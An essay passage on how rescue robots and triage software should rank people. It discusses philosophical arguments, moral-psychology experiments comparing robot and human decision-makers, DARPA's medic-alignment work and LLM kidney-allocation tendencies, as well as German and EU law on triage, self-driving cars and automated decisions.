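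If Ruth were safe on dry land with a boat, most philosophers would presumably let her row to Danny instead of Paul, despite Danny's lower odds. If someone is allowed to save a daughter before two strangers with the same odds, they are in effect allowed to count her life at least twice. Counting Danny twice gives 2 × 30% = 60%, which beats Paul's 50%. But if Paul's wife were trapped with him, also had a 50% chance, and could leave on the same trip, Danny's life would have to count more than 3.3 times for him to come first. Tenenbaum would reject this framing because it gives lives something like a price. The maker of a household robot would still need to limit how much extra weight family gets, because otherwise the robot would let a whole street of people drown for a 30% chance of saving Danny.

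### Reasons that do not depend on favouritism

An impartial rescuer can also care about relationships because of their effects. Suppose Paul looks after his brother, who needs a breathing machine that only Paul knows how to run. If Paul's death would raise his brother's risk of death by q, going to Paul saves 0.5 × (1 + q) expected lives, which is more than Ruth's 0.6 if q is greater than 0.2. If the brother would suffer but not die, a utilitarian would count that too, but give it less weight than a death.

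This looks like Godwin's argument for saving Archbishop Fénelon, which critics say disregards the chambermaid's standing as a person. But a deontologist could accept that Paul's brother has his own claim as a fourth person in danger, because he may lose his life, whereas Fénelon's readers would only miss some moral improvement. It would be harder to justify moving a parent ahead of a childless man merely because more people would grieve.

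Even a strong claim like the brother's may not be a reason to move Paul up the order. If the rescue service can send a nurse to the brother within the hour, q falls almost to zero and Ruth goes first again. The robot would do better to give the service the brother's address than to move Paul up. It also could not easily check that the brother exists, and people would soon learn to invent relatives who depend on them.

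Keeping families together is a weaker reason to change the order. With two trips, taking Ruth and Danny instead of Ruth and Paul lowers the expected number of survivors by 0.2. If their chances are independent, mother and son both survive only 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of the time. The swap would therefore be worthwhile only if their surviving together were worth at least 0.2 / 0.18, or about 1.1 lives. If Danny's chance were 49%, it would need to be worth only about 3% of a life, so family ties could reasonably decide between people whose chances are nearly equal. A service can also put relatives in the same ambulance or send them to the same hospital, usually without taking anyone else's place.

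Whether people cooperate can matter much more. Suppose Ruth will not leave until her son Danny is out, and the robot cannot or may not force her. With two trips, it can no longer save Ruth and Paul, so it must choose between Danny and Ruth, with 0.9 expected lives saved, and Paul and Danny, with 0.8. A strictly impartial robot should now fetch Danny first. With only one trip, it should go to Paul, so Ruth loses the rescue she would have had if she had agreed to leave, and her refusal does not help Danny.

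She may be bluffing. Let p be the chance that she would really refuse, and suppose that if the robot goes to her first and she refuses, it wastes one trip and uses the other to save Paul. Going to her first then saves an expected 1.1 − 0.6p lives, so fetching Danny first is better once p is more than a third. Paul could complain that he is dying because of Ruth's stubbornness. The robot's designers could answer that a refusal they cannot override limits the rescue just as a jammed door would. But if people know that the service gives way, more of them will refuse, and a man who lives alone has nobody to refuse for.

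Planning ahead can avoid some of these conflicts. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, many people stayed in flooded homes because rescuers would not take their pets. The US Congress then required emergency plans to provide for animals.

### People who get into danger while helping

Eskens argues that someone whose rescue attempt fails may deserve a better chance than the person they tried to save. In the main example, Anne is stuck on a track in front of a runaway trolley. Claire is running to stop it but has only a 30% chance of arriving in time. Beth, a stranger, could raise Anne's chance of survival to 70% by trying to pull her free, but if she fails, she will be stuck on another track in front of a second trolley. She tries and fails. Claire arrives in time after all, but she can save only one of the two women.

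Anne would have been safe if Beth had stayed away, but Beth could not have known that. Beth took a serious risk that nobody could have demanded of her, and Eskens holds that Anne therefore owes her something. Anne cannot act, so Claire may meet this obligation for her by giving Beth the better chance. Eskens compares this to lending an absent friend's bike to someone the friend had promised it to for the day.

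One objection is that Beth chose her risk and Anne did not. Eskens replies with the case of Faisal, who leaves his hiding place to stop a man who is stabbing people and is badly hurt. It would be strange for paramedics to treat Faisal after equally injured victims because he chose to intervene.

Eskens does not think that Beth should be certain of rescue, since Anne probably does not owe her that much. If Claire gave Beth a 70% chance instead of 50%, Beth's overall risk of dying when she decided to help would have been 9% instead of 15%. Eskens leaves open what Claire should do if she cannot divide the chances and can only pick one of them. A machine could make a 70:30 draw instantly, so its designers would not have that problem. But Eskens assumes that both people are equally easy to save and does not say how to weigh the debt against a difference in survival chance, so the designers would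 have to decide that themselves.

The debt is also only Anne's, so it can move Beth ahead of Anne but not ahead of a third person who owes Beth nothing. A firefighter who gets trapped while taking risks beyond her duty could have priority over the man she went in to save, but not over his neighbour. Utilitarians might give her priority over the neighbour too, if the promise of rescue made enough people willing to help.

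If Ruth had been trapped while trying to reach Danny, Eskens's argument would not put her ahead of her son, because Eskens accepts that a debt of this kind lapses if the person owed does not want repayment, and Ruth does not want to be saved before Danny. Similarly, if Spooner had been trapped while trying to free Sarah, his shout of "Save her!" would have released her from any debt. The robot would again have had to compare his 45% chance of survival with her 11% and decide whether he could give up his place.

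## What do the public and medics want from a machine that ranks people?

Sundvall and colleagues, whose paper opens with the crash in *I, Robot*, asked people to judge a boating accident. On a cold autumn day, two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat. All three fall into the water and drift apart. A lifeguard, human in some versions and a robot in others, has time to rescue either the two motorboaters or the fisherman.

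In the story, a lifeguard who only counts lives should go to the motorboaters, but many people feel that an innocent man should not drown so that the people who hit him can live. Sundvall and colleagues call this feeling "folk justice". They ran seven experiments with 3,752 people, plus a web survey of about 19,000 people.

### Blame against numbers

In the first experiment, 216 Finnish speakers read that the human or robot lifeguard had saved either the fisherman or the motorboaters, and rated their moral approval of the decision from 1 to 7. They rated the robot's decision about one point higher when it saved the fisherman than when it saved the motorboaters. For the human lifeguard, the difference was only 0.3 points, which could be due to chance.

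The team then tested whether this depended on the type of robot. An android that could think for itself lost approval for saving the motorboaters, but a floating drone that only followed its program did not. When the researchers gave the drone the ability to think and took it away from the android, both lost approval. Either a human-like body or a human-like mind may therefore be enough to make people judge a robot more strictly, though these experiments had only about 30 to 45 people per version of the story.

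The web survey, run with Finland's public broadcaster, covered only the robot. On average, respondents rated the acceptability of saving the fisherman at 6.3 out of 7 and of saving the two drunk motorboaters at 2.9. When a motor fault caused the crash instead, the ratings were 4.9 for saving the fisherman and 5.1 for saving the motorboaters. Anyone could take part, and everyone saw the drunken version first, which may have affected their second answers. Still, a 3.4-point lead for saving the fisherman became a 0.2-point lead for saving the motorboaters when nobody was to blame.

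Saving twice as many people made little difference in that second version. Part of the reason may be that the survey asked how acceptable each rescue was, not which one the robot should choose. Saving the fisherman and saving the motorboaters each got the top score from more than a third of respondents. Many people may have thought that the robot would do nothing wrong by saving either.

Later experiments separated blame from numbers more carefully. In one, with 912 English speakers, either the fisherman or the motorboaters were drunk. Participants rated saving the guilty party 2.3 points less acceptable than saving the innocent one. The gap was 1.6 points in a repeat with 811 Czech speakers. In the last experiment, with 915 English speakers, either everyone was drunk, or everyone was sober and sudden waves caused the crash. This time, participants clearly preferred the lifeguard to save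 two people instead of one, even when everyone was drunk. The researchers took this to suggest that people had wanted to protect the innocent more than to punish the guilty.

The table shows how much lower the robot scored than a human who made the same choice.

| Who was to blame | Whom the lifeguard saved | Robot's score below the human's |
|---|---|---|
| The fisherman | The fisherman | 0.69 (English speakers), 0.76 (Czechs) |
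| The motorboaters | The motorboaters | 0.06 (English speakers), 0.40 (Czechs) |
| Everyone or no one | The fisherman | 0.49 |
| Everyone or no one | The motorboaters | 0.05 |

The two gaps below 0.1 could easily be due to chance. The largest gaps are for saving one guilty man instead of two innocent people, which is wrong by both standards. When blame was equal, the robot lost approval for saving the smaller number. People mostly held robots and humans to the same standards but judged robots more harshly for breaking them.

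### How much harsher are people on robots?

Across the experiments, robot lifeguards were rated 0.17 standard deviations lower than human ones. The gap was 0.29 for saving a guilty party and 0.06, which could be chance, for saving an innocent one. If the ratings were normally distributed, a gap of 0.29 would mean that a randomly chosen rating of a human was higher than one of a robot about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The effect of blame was much larger, at over one standard deviation for both robots and humans.

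Sundvall and colleagues can only speculate about the cause. People may sympathise with a human who has to make a terrible choice, but think a robot has no such excuse because it feels nothing and risks nothing. They may also think the only reason to use a robot is to get better decisions. Spooner's complaint that a human would have known to save the child fits this pattern, since he blames the robot for a choice he might have forgiven in a frightened diver.

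Earlier research on trolley problems suggested that people want robots to be more utilitarian than humans. In a 2015 experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues, people thought it more wrong for a human to sacrifice one person to save five than to do nothing, but more wrong for a robot to do nothing. The boating experiments give little support to this idea, because the preference for saving two people over one was about as strong when a human was deciding as when a robot was. The 2015 result may come from the trolley story itself, since people may find it odd for a robot to stand by.

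A robot's appearance can also affect how people judge its decisions. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023) reports an experiment in which 624 people judged sacrificial dilemmas beside a photograph of a human or one of four robots. They disapproved more of utilitarian decisions by the creepy-looking robots than by the pleasant-looking ones or the human. The effect disappeared in a second experiment that used only a symbol for the face. Ratings of "a robot" in a written story may therefore poorly predict how people would judge the drones and robot dogs that search disaster sites today.

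Applying the boating results to the crash in the film is risky. The boating scenarios don't include survival chances of 45% and 11%, a child, or a person asking the lifeguard to save someone else. Spooner and Sarah were both innocent, so the closest version is the one with sudden waves, where people preferred to save two people over one. The ratio between Spooner's and Sarah's chances is larger, at about 4 to 1 rather than 2 to 1. But someone can care about how many people are left to drown without caring about their odds, and saving either Spooner or Sarah leaves one person behind.

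The experiments do suggest one way public opinion could change the robot's ranking. If Spooner had caused the crash by driving drunk, many people would presumably want the robot to save Sarah despite her worse chance. That preference would be hard for a robot to follow responsibly. The participants learned from the story who was to blame, but a robot at a real crash would have seconds to decide, and a driver who smells of alcohol may have been hit by someone else.

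### Forcing medicine on a patient

*Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to the question of whether a machine may overrule someone, because its story includes a patient who refuses treatment, while nobody in the boating story refuses help. In 2035, a patient in involuntary treatment refuses medicine, and the chief physician insists that the patient take it. Lena, an experienced nurse, knows that the drug is not absolutely indispensable. She either forces the patient to take it or disobeys the doctor. In another version, Lena is a robot and relies on a medical database instead of experience.

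An anthropologist first read the version with a forceful robot to 30 care home residents in southern Finland, whose average age was 80. Most reacted with fear or aversion, mainly because the patient had lost control over what happened. Some focused on this so much that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Residents who needed the most care reacted a little less strongly, and a few thought they would get used to anything.

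The residents disagreed about whether a human nurse would be better. Some thought it would be worse for a human to use force, because a human would know what they were doing. Many others said that a patient could at least ask a human for reasons, and that the nurse could check with the doctor. One 85-year-old man preferred to trust another person, "who's a mammal like me". Two-thirds of the residents held the doctor or the programmer responsible for what the robot did, and many were adamant that the robot was not responsible.

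The team then ran four experiments with 2,150 people in total. Participants rated the nurse's conduct from 1 to 7 on ten statements, such as that it was morally right, inhumane or respectful of the patient's rights. In every experiment, a robot that forced the medicine on the patient scored lower than a human who did the same.

| What the experiment varied | People analysed | Version | Robot's score below the human's for using force |
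|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 135 | Basic story | 0.97 |
| Competence | 981 | Colleagues praise the nurse | 0.58 |
| Competence | 981 | The nurse keeps making mistakes | 0.68 |
| Outcome | 267 | The patient is unchanged the next day | 0.56 |
| Outcome | 267 | The patient dies the next day | 0.70 |
| Chain of command | 500 | A human or an AI doctor gives the order | About 0.7 |

The last figure is an average. The published result, 1.44, appears to be the sum of the gap under a human doctor and the gap under an AI doctor.

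When the nurse respected the refusal, people generally rated the robot about as highly as the human, and sometimes higher. They objected to the robot using force, but not to it making a decision, even one that disobeyed a doctor.

People rated both human and robot nurses higher when they were competent, but competence affected judgments of the two differently. They wanted a competent human nurse to disobey the doctor and respect the patient, but they wanted one who kept making mistakes to follow orders, even though this meant using force. They still wanted the robot to leave the patient alone even when its colleagues doubted its abilities.

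People rated the nurse lower when the patient died of a sudden illness the next day than when the patient lived, although the nurse had nothing to do with the death. Philosophers call this effect moral luck. It did not stop people from penalizing the robot for using force. After a real disaster, a rescue service should likewise expect people to judge a ranking partly by who died, including people whom no ranking could have saved.

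The team also replaced the human doctor with an AI, an idea that came from a study of missile strikes by Malle and colleagues. In that study, people blamed a human pilot more for disobeying an order than for obeying it, but blamed an AI equally in both cases. In the hospital scenario, replacing the doctor with an AI made no clear difference to the robot's penalty. People approved most of a robot nurse that disobeyed an AI doctor.

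If people react to rescue in the same way, they would judge a robot more harshly than a diver for dragging an unwilling man from a car. But people might accept force more readily when it saves a life, and the patient could do without the drug, whereas rescue gave Spooner a 45% chance of survival. The cases also differ because the patient was already in involuntary treatment, so some participants may have doubted the patient's capacity to refuse.

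In the story, respecting the patient also means disobeying the doctor, so the results cannot show how much of the approval came from each. In the original wording, the human nurse "decides" what to do, while the robot "calculates" that it is better to follow or defy the order. This difference may have made the robot's use of force seem colder, but it cannot explain everything, because the robot also "calculated" when it respected the patient and its rating did not suffer.

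The biggest difference is that neither the patient's refusal nor the nurse's decision to overrule it deprives anyone else of help. In the river, overruling Spooner meant leaving Sarah. The experiments therefore provide fairly good evidence about refusal when there is enough help for everyone, but little about yielding help to someone else.

### Switching off life support

*Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 people on a case where nobody can ask the patient what he wants. He has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident. A human doctor or an AI predicts that he will most likely never regain consciousness. The doctor, or a robot physician, then turns off his life support or keeps it on.

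People approved more of turning off life support than of keeping the man alive, but the robot scored lower than a human doctor for turning it off, by 0.76 points among English speakers and 0.52 among Czech speakers. When the decision was to keep the man alive, the scores for the robot and the doctor did not clearly differ. Further experiments varied who made the recommendation and who carried it out. For turning off life support, approval was highest when both were human, lower when only one was, and lowest when both were machines.

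In these experiments, the robot lost approval for the choice that people liked better, which complicates the conclusion that people punish robots for making the worse choice. Laakasuo and colleagues concede that none of their hypotheses held consistently, and they treat the whole series as exploratory. No theory yet predicts which decisions people will resent from a machine, so a designer cannot use these experiments to predict how people would react to a robot that left a child in a river.

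The same research group produced the boating, nursing and life-support studies. The group tested people in several countries and replicated many of its own findings, which is reassuring. But because the studies share authors and methods, including the use of short written stories, they are weaker evidence of a general pattern than the same number of studies by unrelated teams would be.

In one experiment that bears directly on stated wishes, 830 people read a story about a conscious, terminally ill patient who is suffocating and repeatedly asks to die. Depending on the version, the doctor, human or robot, never starts a respirator, removes one, gives dangerous pain relief or gives a lethal dose. Humans scored higher than robots overall. The gap was small enough to be chance only for removing the respirator, where it was 0.29 points. The paper suggests that people may stop minding a robot's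 involvement when the patient has asked for it. This is thin support for the view that robots should obey Spooner, because the true gap for removing the respirator could have been as large as 0.70, and a clear gap remained for the lethal dose, which the patient had also requested.

The team also tested whether people think machines are less competent. When colleagues praised both the human and the robot, people approved of them almost equally for turning off life support, but they now rated the robot 0.47 points lower than the human for keeping it on. Competence seems to matter, but praising both did not remove the difference entirely.

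In the final experiment, which had no human doctor for comparison, an AI turned off the life support. Its past predictions had been right between 77% and 97% of the time, and its method was either easy or hard to explain. People slightly preferred more accurate systems and explainable ones. An extra 12 percentage points of accuracy made up for the lack of an explanation. This gives a rescue service only limited support for using the most accurate survival model available even if its method is hard to explain, because people read the accuracy figure in a story and had no reason to doubt it, whereas the survival scores that hospitals use have often turned out to be less accurate than their designers expected.

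### Setting a machine to match a medic

Medics may want something different from the public, because they would have to work with the machine. Experienced medics disagree about hard triage decisions even when they agree about the medical facts, so DARPA's In the Moment programme tries to build software that decides as a particular medic would. It then tests whether that medic is more willing to delegate to that software.

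McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, describe four attributes on which medics differ:

- Merit focus is how far a medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened.
- Affiliation focus is how far a medic favours patients connected to their own unit.
- Personal safety is how much a medic protects themselves when triage is dangerous.
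- Search or stay is whether a medic looks for more casualties or continues treating the current ones.

Merit focus is close to the folk justice of the boating experiments, and affiliation focus measures loyalty, whether or not that loyalty is justified. The researchers score each medic on each attribute from their answers to a series of dilemmas. They then adjust a language model to match those scores, show the medic its decisions, and ask how much the medic trusts this decision-maker. The medic also sees decisions by a model with very different scores and by an unadjusted baseline model.

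Adjusting a model in this way does not always require retraining it. In 2024, researchers connected with the programme released the Medical Triage Alignment dataset, which has 62 written triage scenarios and covers six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and moral desert (whether a patient deserves help). They described the desired attribute in the model's instructions and asked the model to choose. Changing a few sentences can therefore make the same software favour the victim over the attacker for one medic and ignore the difference for another. A later system, ALIGN, lets users compare models and settings side by side.

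McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people, most of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, and report trust results for 64. Medics trusted a decision-maker more when its decisions matched their own priorities, but the correlation was weak (about 0.22), and the match accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. When they had to choose between a model matched to their priorities and the baseline, they delegated to the matched one 85% of the time.

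The 85% figure comes from medics choosing between two machines, so it does not show that they would rather delegate to the matched model than to a colleague, or than make the decision themselves. It does show that medics notice and care about the priorities behind a ranking, even when the software is otherwise similar. A single standard setting would therefore probably annoy many of them.

The medics' scores also predicted some of their behaviour in virtual reality, including whom they treated first and whom they evacuated. That makes the scores more believable, since people do not always act as they say they would. But virtual reality is still very different from a real explosion, where a medic is tired and frightened and may know the casualties.

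In October 2025, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran similar tests in Colchester and at Brize Norton, using DARPA's methods. The tests covered merit and affiliation, but also how a medic weighs the length and quality of the life a patient could have afterwards. Participants worked through scenarios on a desktop and in virtual reality, then read decisions by a "lead medic" whose priorities matched or clashed with theirs. They decided whether they would delegate to this medic, and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Dstl's account, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (March 2026), gives no results.

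Hiding the AI lets the researchers measure the effect of shared priorities separately from people's feelings about machines. But the boating and nursing experiments suggest that those feelings matter, especially when a decision goes against what people think is right. A medic might willingly delegate to an unnamed colleague who leaves a wounded soldier for later, but be much less forgiving after learning that the colleague is a computer.

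### How language models choose between patients

Even unadjusted language models have tendencies. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with people who had answered the same questions in earlier studies. Each question described two patients who needed the only available kidney. The patients could differ in age, how much they drank before they became ill, and how many family members depended on them. Some of the 14 pairs differed in only one respect, while others forced a trade-off, such as choosing between an older patient and a younger one who drank more. The researchers gave each model the full set 60 times.

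The models' choices mostly matched those of the majority of people, who gave the kidney to the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They matched less often on dependants. Most people chose the patient with more dependants, but Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the one with fewer, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models made the same choice as most people when the patients differed only in dependants, but a different one when they also differed in age or drinking.

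All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and today's models may choose differently. The result is still a reason to test attributes together, because a model can match people on each one separately and then combine them in a way that people would not. For example, a triage model that correctly favors both children and people with a better survival chance could still give an unexpected answer when the child has the worse chance, as in the river case.

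The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Across all the pairs, 17% of human answers went against the majority's choice, while between 0.2% and 6% of each model's answers went against its own usual choice. The models also rarely chose to toss a coin when given that option, though people often did. Further training on a small number of human decisions made the models choose more like people and express indecision more often, but it did not fully reproduce human uncertainty.

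Dickerson and colleagues worry that a model that always gives the same answer hides reasonable disagreement. This is a fair objection to a model that advises a committee, because the committee should know that many people would choose the other patient. It is less clearly an objection to a rescue robot, which has to choose one person to rescue first. If 83% of people would save Spooner and 17% would save Sarah, a robot that copied them would go to Sarah in 17 crashes out of 100. This would be an unusual weighted lottery, because the weights come from public opinion rather than from each person's chance of survival. The split can arise even if nobody is undecided, and those who would always save Spooner would be as dissatisfied with it as those who would always save Sarah.

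The models' tendency to choose a person rather than toss a coin matters more when two people's chances are nearly equal, because even unbiased estimates will then often put them in the wrong order. A firm ranking in such cases gives the medic false confidence. Designers could avoid this by having the model report when the gap between the two estimates is smaller than the likely error, without making it imitate human hesitation.

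### Whose priorities count?

A medic's agreement with a machine does not show that the machine is right. Suppose a medic strongly favours soldiers from his own unit. A model set to match him will favour them too, and he will probably prefer it to the baseline. If every medic in the unit shares this preference, they could all approve of a model that leaves worse-injured strangers until last. Likewise, a medic who cares a great deal about quality of life could end up with a model that ranks disabled patients lower, and would see nothing wrong with its decisions.

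Matching the machine to each medic also makes a casualty's place in the order depend on whose settings are in use. If two men have equal injuries and one attacked the other, their order might change when a new medic comes on duty. The order already varies between human medics, but few people would call that an advantage. A machine could apply one public rule to everyone, and In the Moment would give up that consistency to win the medics' trust.

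People can also agree with a machine because it has changed their minds. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people moral dilemmas after other sources had answered against the usual moral view. Some participants heard a group of six actors, and others heard what they believed was an AI but was actually a researcher playing recorded messages. The supposed AI shifted people's answers almost as much as the human group did when it added a sentence or two of ethical reasoning, but had less influence when it gave only answers. A medic who reads the software's reasons may therefore approve a ranking they would otherwise have rejected. Measuring medics' priorities before they see the software's decisions, as In the Moment does, is a sensible precaution.

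None of these measurements includes patients' wishes. In the Moment scores whether a medic favours the blameless or comrades, but not whether the medic would respect a casualty who says "save her, not me". The British trial adds quality and length of life, but not what the patient wants. The kidney study counts how many drinks and dependants each patient has, but not whether one patient might want the other to have the kidney. McVay and colleagues list support for patient advocates and the use of patients' own treatment priorities only as possible future directions.

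Researchers could measure respect for yielding much as they measure the other attributes. They could describe a man with a 45% chance of survival who asks a medic to save a trapped girl instead, and then vary the girl's chance. A medic who would choose the girl at 30% but not at 20% would give up at least 15 percentage points of survival chance to respect the man's request, but not 25. Researchers could also ask members of the public, whose answers might depend on whether they imagined themselves as the man, the girl or the medic.

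## What does the law allow?

Few countries have passed a law on who gets help when there isn't enough for everyone. Germany passed one in 2022 that made chance of survival the deciding criterion, but its constitutional court voided the law less than three years later.

### Germany's triage law

At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, German doctors had only the recommendations of medical societies on how to allocate ventilators if they ran out. A group of people with severe disabilities complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that parliament was failing to protect them from discrimination. On 16 December 2021 the court agreed. The German constitution forbids disadvantaging anyone because of a disability, and the court held that parliament had to act without delay to prevent this in triage.

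The court accepted a patient's chance of surviving the present illness as a criterion, according to Deutscher Behindertenrat's *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts (BVerfG)*, a statement by an alliance of disability organisations. The judges worried that doctors would lump disability together with other illnesses, or assume that disabled patients recover badly. Dederer (2021), in *Keine Triage ohne gesetzliche Grundlage*, pointed out that the court had strictly required only protection against disability discrimination, but argued that such a rule would make sense only as part of a general triage law.

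Parliament responded with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act, which Library of Congress' *Germany* describes. It applied only when an infectious disease had at least partly caused a shortage of intensive care, so it would not have covered a car crash. Doctors had to decide solely by each patient's current and short-term probability of survival, and could not count age, disability or frailty as such. Two doctors experienced in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree. If they disagreed, a third joined them and the majority decided, according to Alpmann Schmidt's *Triage-Regelungen verfassungswidrig* (2026), a case summary for law students.

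If Spooner and Sarah had been pandemic patients and only one bed had been available, he would have received it under section 5c. Doctors could not have favored her because of her age. Software could have estimated his 45% and her 11% chance of survival, but doctors would still have had to make the decision.

Section 5c also forbade doctors to take a bed from one patient and give it to another with a better chance of survival. Verfassungsblog's *Für eine Neuregelung der pandemiebedingten Triage* (2024) argues that this ban made all the other triage rules practically irrelevant. Patients mostly arrive one at a time, and each takes the next free bed and keeps it, so doctors would compare survival chances only when several people needed the last bed at once. Someone with an 11% chance who arrived on Monday would keep the bed even if someone with a 45% chance arrived on Tuesday. Supporters of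 the ban would say that patients with poor odds need this protection.

### Why the court voided it

Fourteen emergency and intensive care doctors challenged section 5c with the support of their union, the Marburger Bund. They won on 23 September 2025, and the court published its order on 4 November.

The court found that Section 5c restricted the freedom to practise an occupation, which the constitution protects and which for doctors includes deciding whether and how to treat a patient. Parliament may restrict this freedom only with a law that it has the power to pass, and the court held that the federal parliament lacked that power. The German constitution leaves to the 16 states any subject that it does not assign to the federation.

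The government's best argument was that the federation may legislate against communicable diseases. The court read this power as covering measures that contain or prevent disease. Section 5c prevented no infections, because it dealt with a shortage that a pandemic had already caused, and it applied equally to patients with heart attacks and patients with the virus. The federal power over public welfare gives no general authority over health care. The court also could not treat section 5c as contract law, because it covered unconscious patients who could not have agreed to a contract. The judges saw no reason why the states could not write workable rules themselves, even if a uniform national rule might be convenient. Two of the eight judges dissented.

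The court therefore never decided whether chance of survival is a fair way to choose between patients, or whether the ban on reassigning beds was lawful. The doctors had also argued that the law violated their freedom of conscience. That argument failed because they had described their work in general terms rather than specific decisions that troubled them.

### What the states have done since

The order left the 2021 duty in force, so German lawmakers must still protect disabled people in triage, but no federal statute now does so. The law firm Heuking's note *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025) explains that doctors decide at their own discretion within professional standards.

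Within days, the disability commissioners of the federal and state governments called for uniform rules, arguing that a person's survival must not depend on where they live (Deutschlandfunk, *Überleben eines Menschen darf nicht vom Wohnort abhängen*, 2025). In December 2025, Berlin's government told a Green member of the city's parliament that it wanted the same rules in all 16 states, but it did not give the timetable requested in *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt* (Wahlen, 2025).

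In June 2026, the state health ministers agreed without a dissenting vote that Germany needs a triage law that protects disabled people and gives doctors legal certainty, according to their published minutes (Gesundheitsministerkonferenz, *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift*, 2026). But they then commissioned a legal opinion on whether the states can pass such a law or whether it has to be federal, even though the court had answered that question nine months earlier. No state appears to have passed a triage law since.

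The states will also have to decide what role a patient's chance of survival should play. In April 2026, the Deutscher Behindertenrat proposed that doctors should ask only whether a patient has a real prospect of surviving treatment. If several patients do, it said, nobody should compare their odds, because the comparison invites discrimination. Under this proposal, Spooner and Sarah might both qualify, and his 45% chance of survival would give him no priority over her 11%. The Deutscher Behindertenrat does not propose another way to choose between them, but a lottery or first come, first served would be consistent with its proposal.

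A German law on rescue robots would probably face the same division of powers. dpa-AFX's *Länder-Widerstände gegen Notfallreform*, a report on a federal reform of emergency care, notes that rescue services are generally a state matter. The reform survived the states' objections. Deutschlandfunk's *Reform der Notfallversorgung kann in Kraft treten* (2026) reports that patients will be assessed in person or by telephone, then directed to an emergency department or an on-call practice based on urgency.

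### Rules for self-driving cars

Germany has no national rule on how a doctor may choose between lives, but it has one for self-driving cars because the federation has power over road traffic. The rule began with an ethics commission set up by the transport ministry and chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. In June 2017 the commission published 20 rules for automated driving. When an accident is unavoidable, the ninth forbids any distinction by personal features, such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids setting victims off against one another, but under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

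Those last two statements look contradictory. To reconcile them, the commission had to address a 2006 judgment in which the constitutional court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state could not sacrifice the innocent people on board to save others on the ground. The commission argued that a programmer's position is different because nobody knows who the victims will be when the programmer writes the rule. If the rule lowers every road user's risk equally, they all have reason to want it, including any who later become victims. The commission admitted that it had not fully agreed on these dilemmas.

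Germany's road traffic act, as amended in 2021, requires a self-driving car's accident-avoidance system to put human life above property and animals. If the system cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics. The act has no rule on whether the system may consider how many people are in danger.

The designers of rescue robots and self-driving cars don't know the victims in advance, and both machines detect particular people before they act. The more important difference is which facts the rule tells the machine to use. A car can count pedestrians without using any data on their health, but a robot that ranks people by their chance of survival has to assess their bodies, and the commission's list of forbidden distinctions includes "physical constitution".

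The commission's condition that a rule must reduce everyone's risk equally is also harder to meet. A rule based on chance circumstances of the accident, such as a jammed door, might meet it, but a rule that counts chronic illness would not.

But there is a reason not to apply the driving rules too strictly to rescue. A car that swerves towards someone puts that person in danger, whereas the robot in the river did not create the danger. The law is generally much harsher on killing than on failing to save, and section 5c allowed doctors to compare patients' survival chances in a way that a car's software is probably not allowed to.

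### The EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act lists certain uses of AI as high-risk, including evaluating and classifying emergency calls, dispatching or prioritizing police, firefighters and ambulances, and triaging patients in emergency health care. A maker can sometimes avoid this classification by showing that its software performs only a preparatory task, but not if the software profiles people. Profiling includes predicting things about people's health, so a survival score would almost certainly count as high-risk.

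The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the training data for bias, document how it works, build in automatic logs and declare how accurate it is. The maker must also design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and override or stop it. A public service that uses the system must assign trained people to oversee it and assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use. People seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

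The AI Act's duties mostly cover how carefully people build and supervise the system, and none of them determines who goes first. The Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. A maker could meet all the Act's requirements with a system that ranks by survival chance, by urgency or by lottery, although equality law limits the choice of criterion.

The Act also covers rescue robots unevenly. A robot dog that sorts casualties for medics is plainly a triage system. A robot that pulls people from a river does not dispatch a crew or provide health care in the usual sense, so its maker could argue that it is not on the list, though it might still be high-risk under product safety law. The Act does not apply to systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes, which would exclude much of the battlefield software that DARPA and Dstl are testing.

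The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that makers needed were late. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement in its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed on fixed dates: 2 December 2027 for uses on the list, including dispatch and triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices. An ambulance service could therefore introduce a new ranking program today without meeting the high-risk duties, although data protection and medical device law already apply.

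### Decisions made by software alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A rescue system's decision to leave someone in a river would surely have such an effect.

Under EU law, a survival score could count as an automated decision even if the software only advises a dispatcher or medic. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a survival score that medics almost always follow, even if they have to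 approve each decision.

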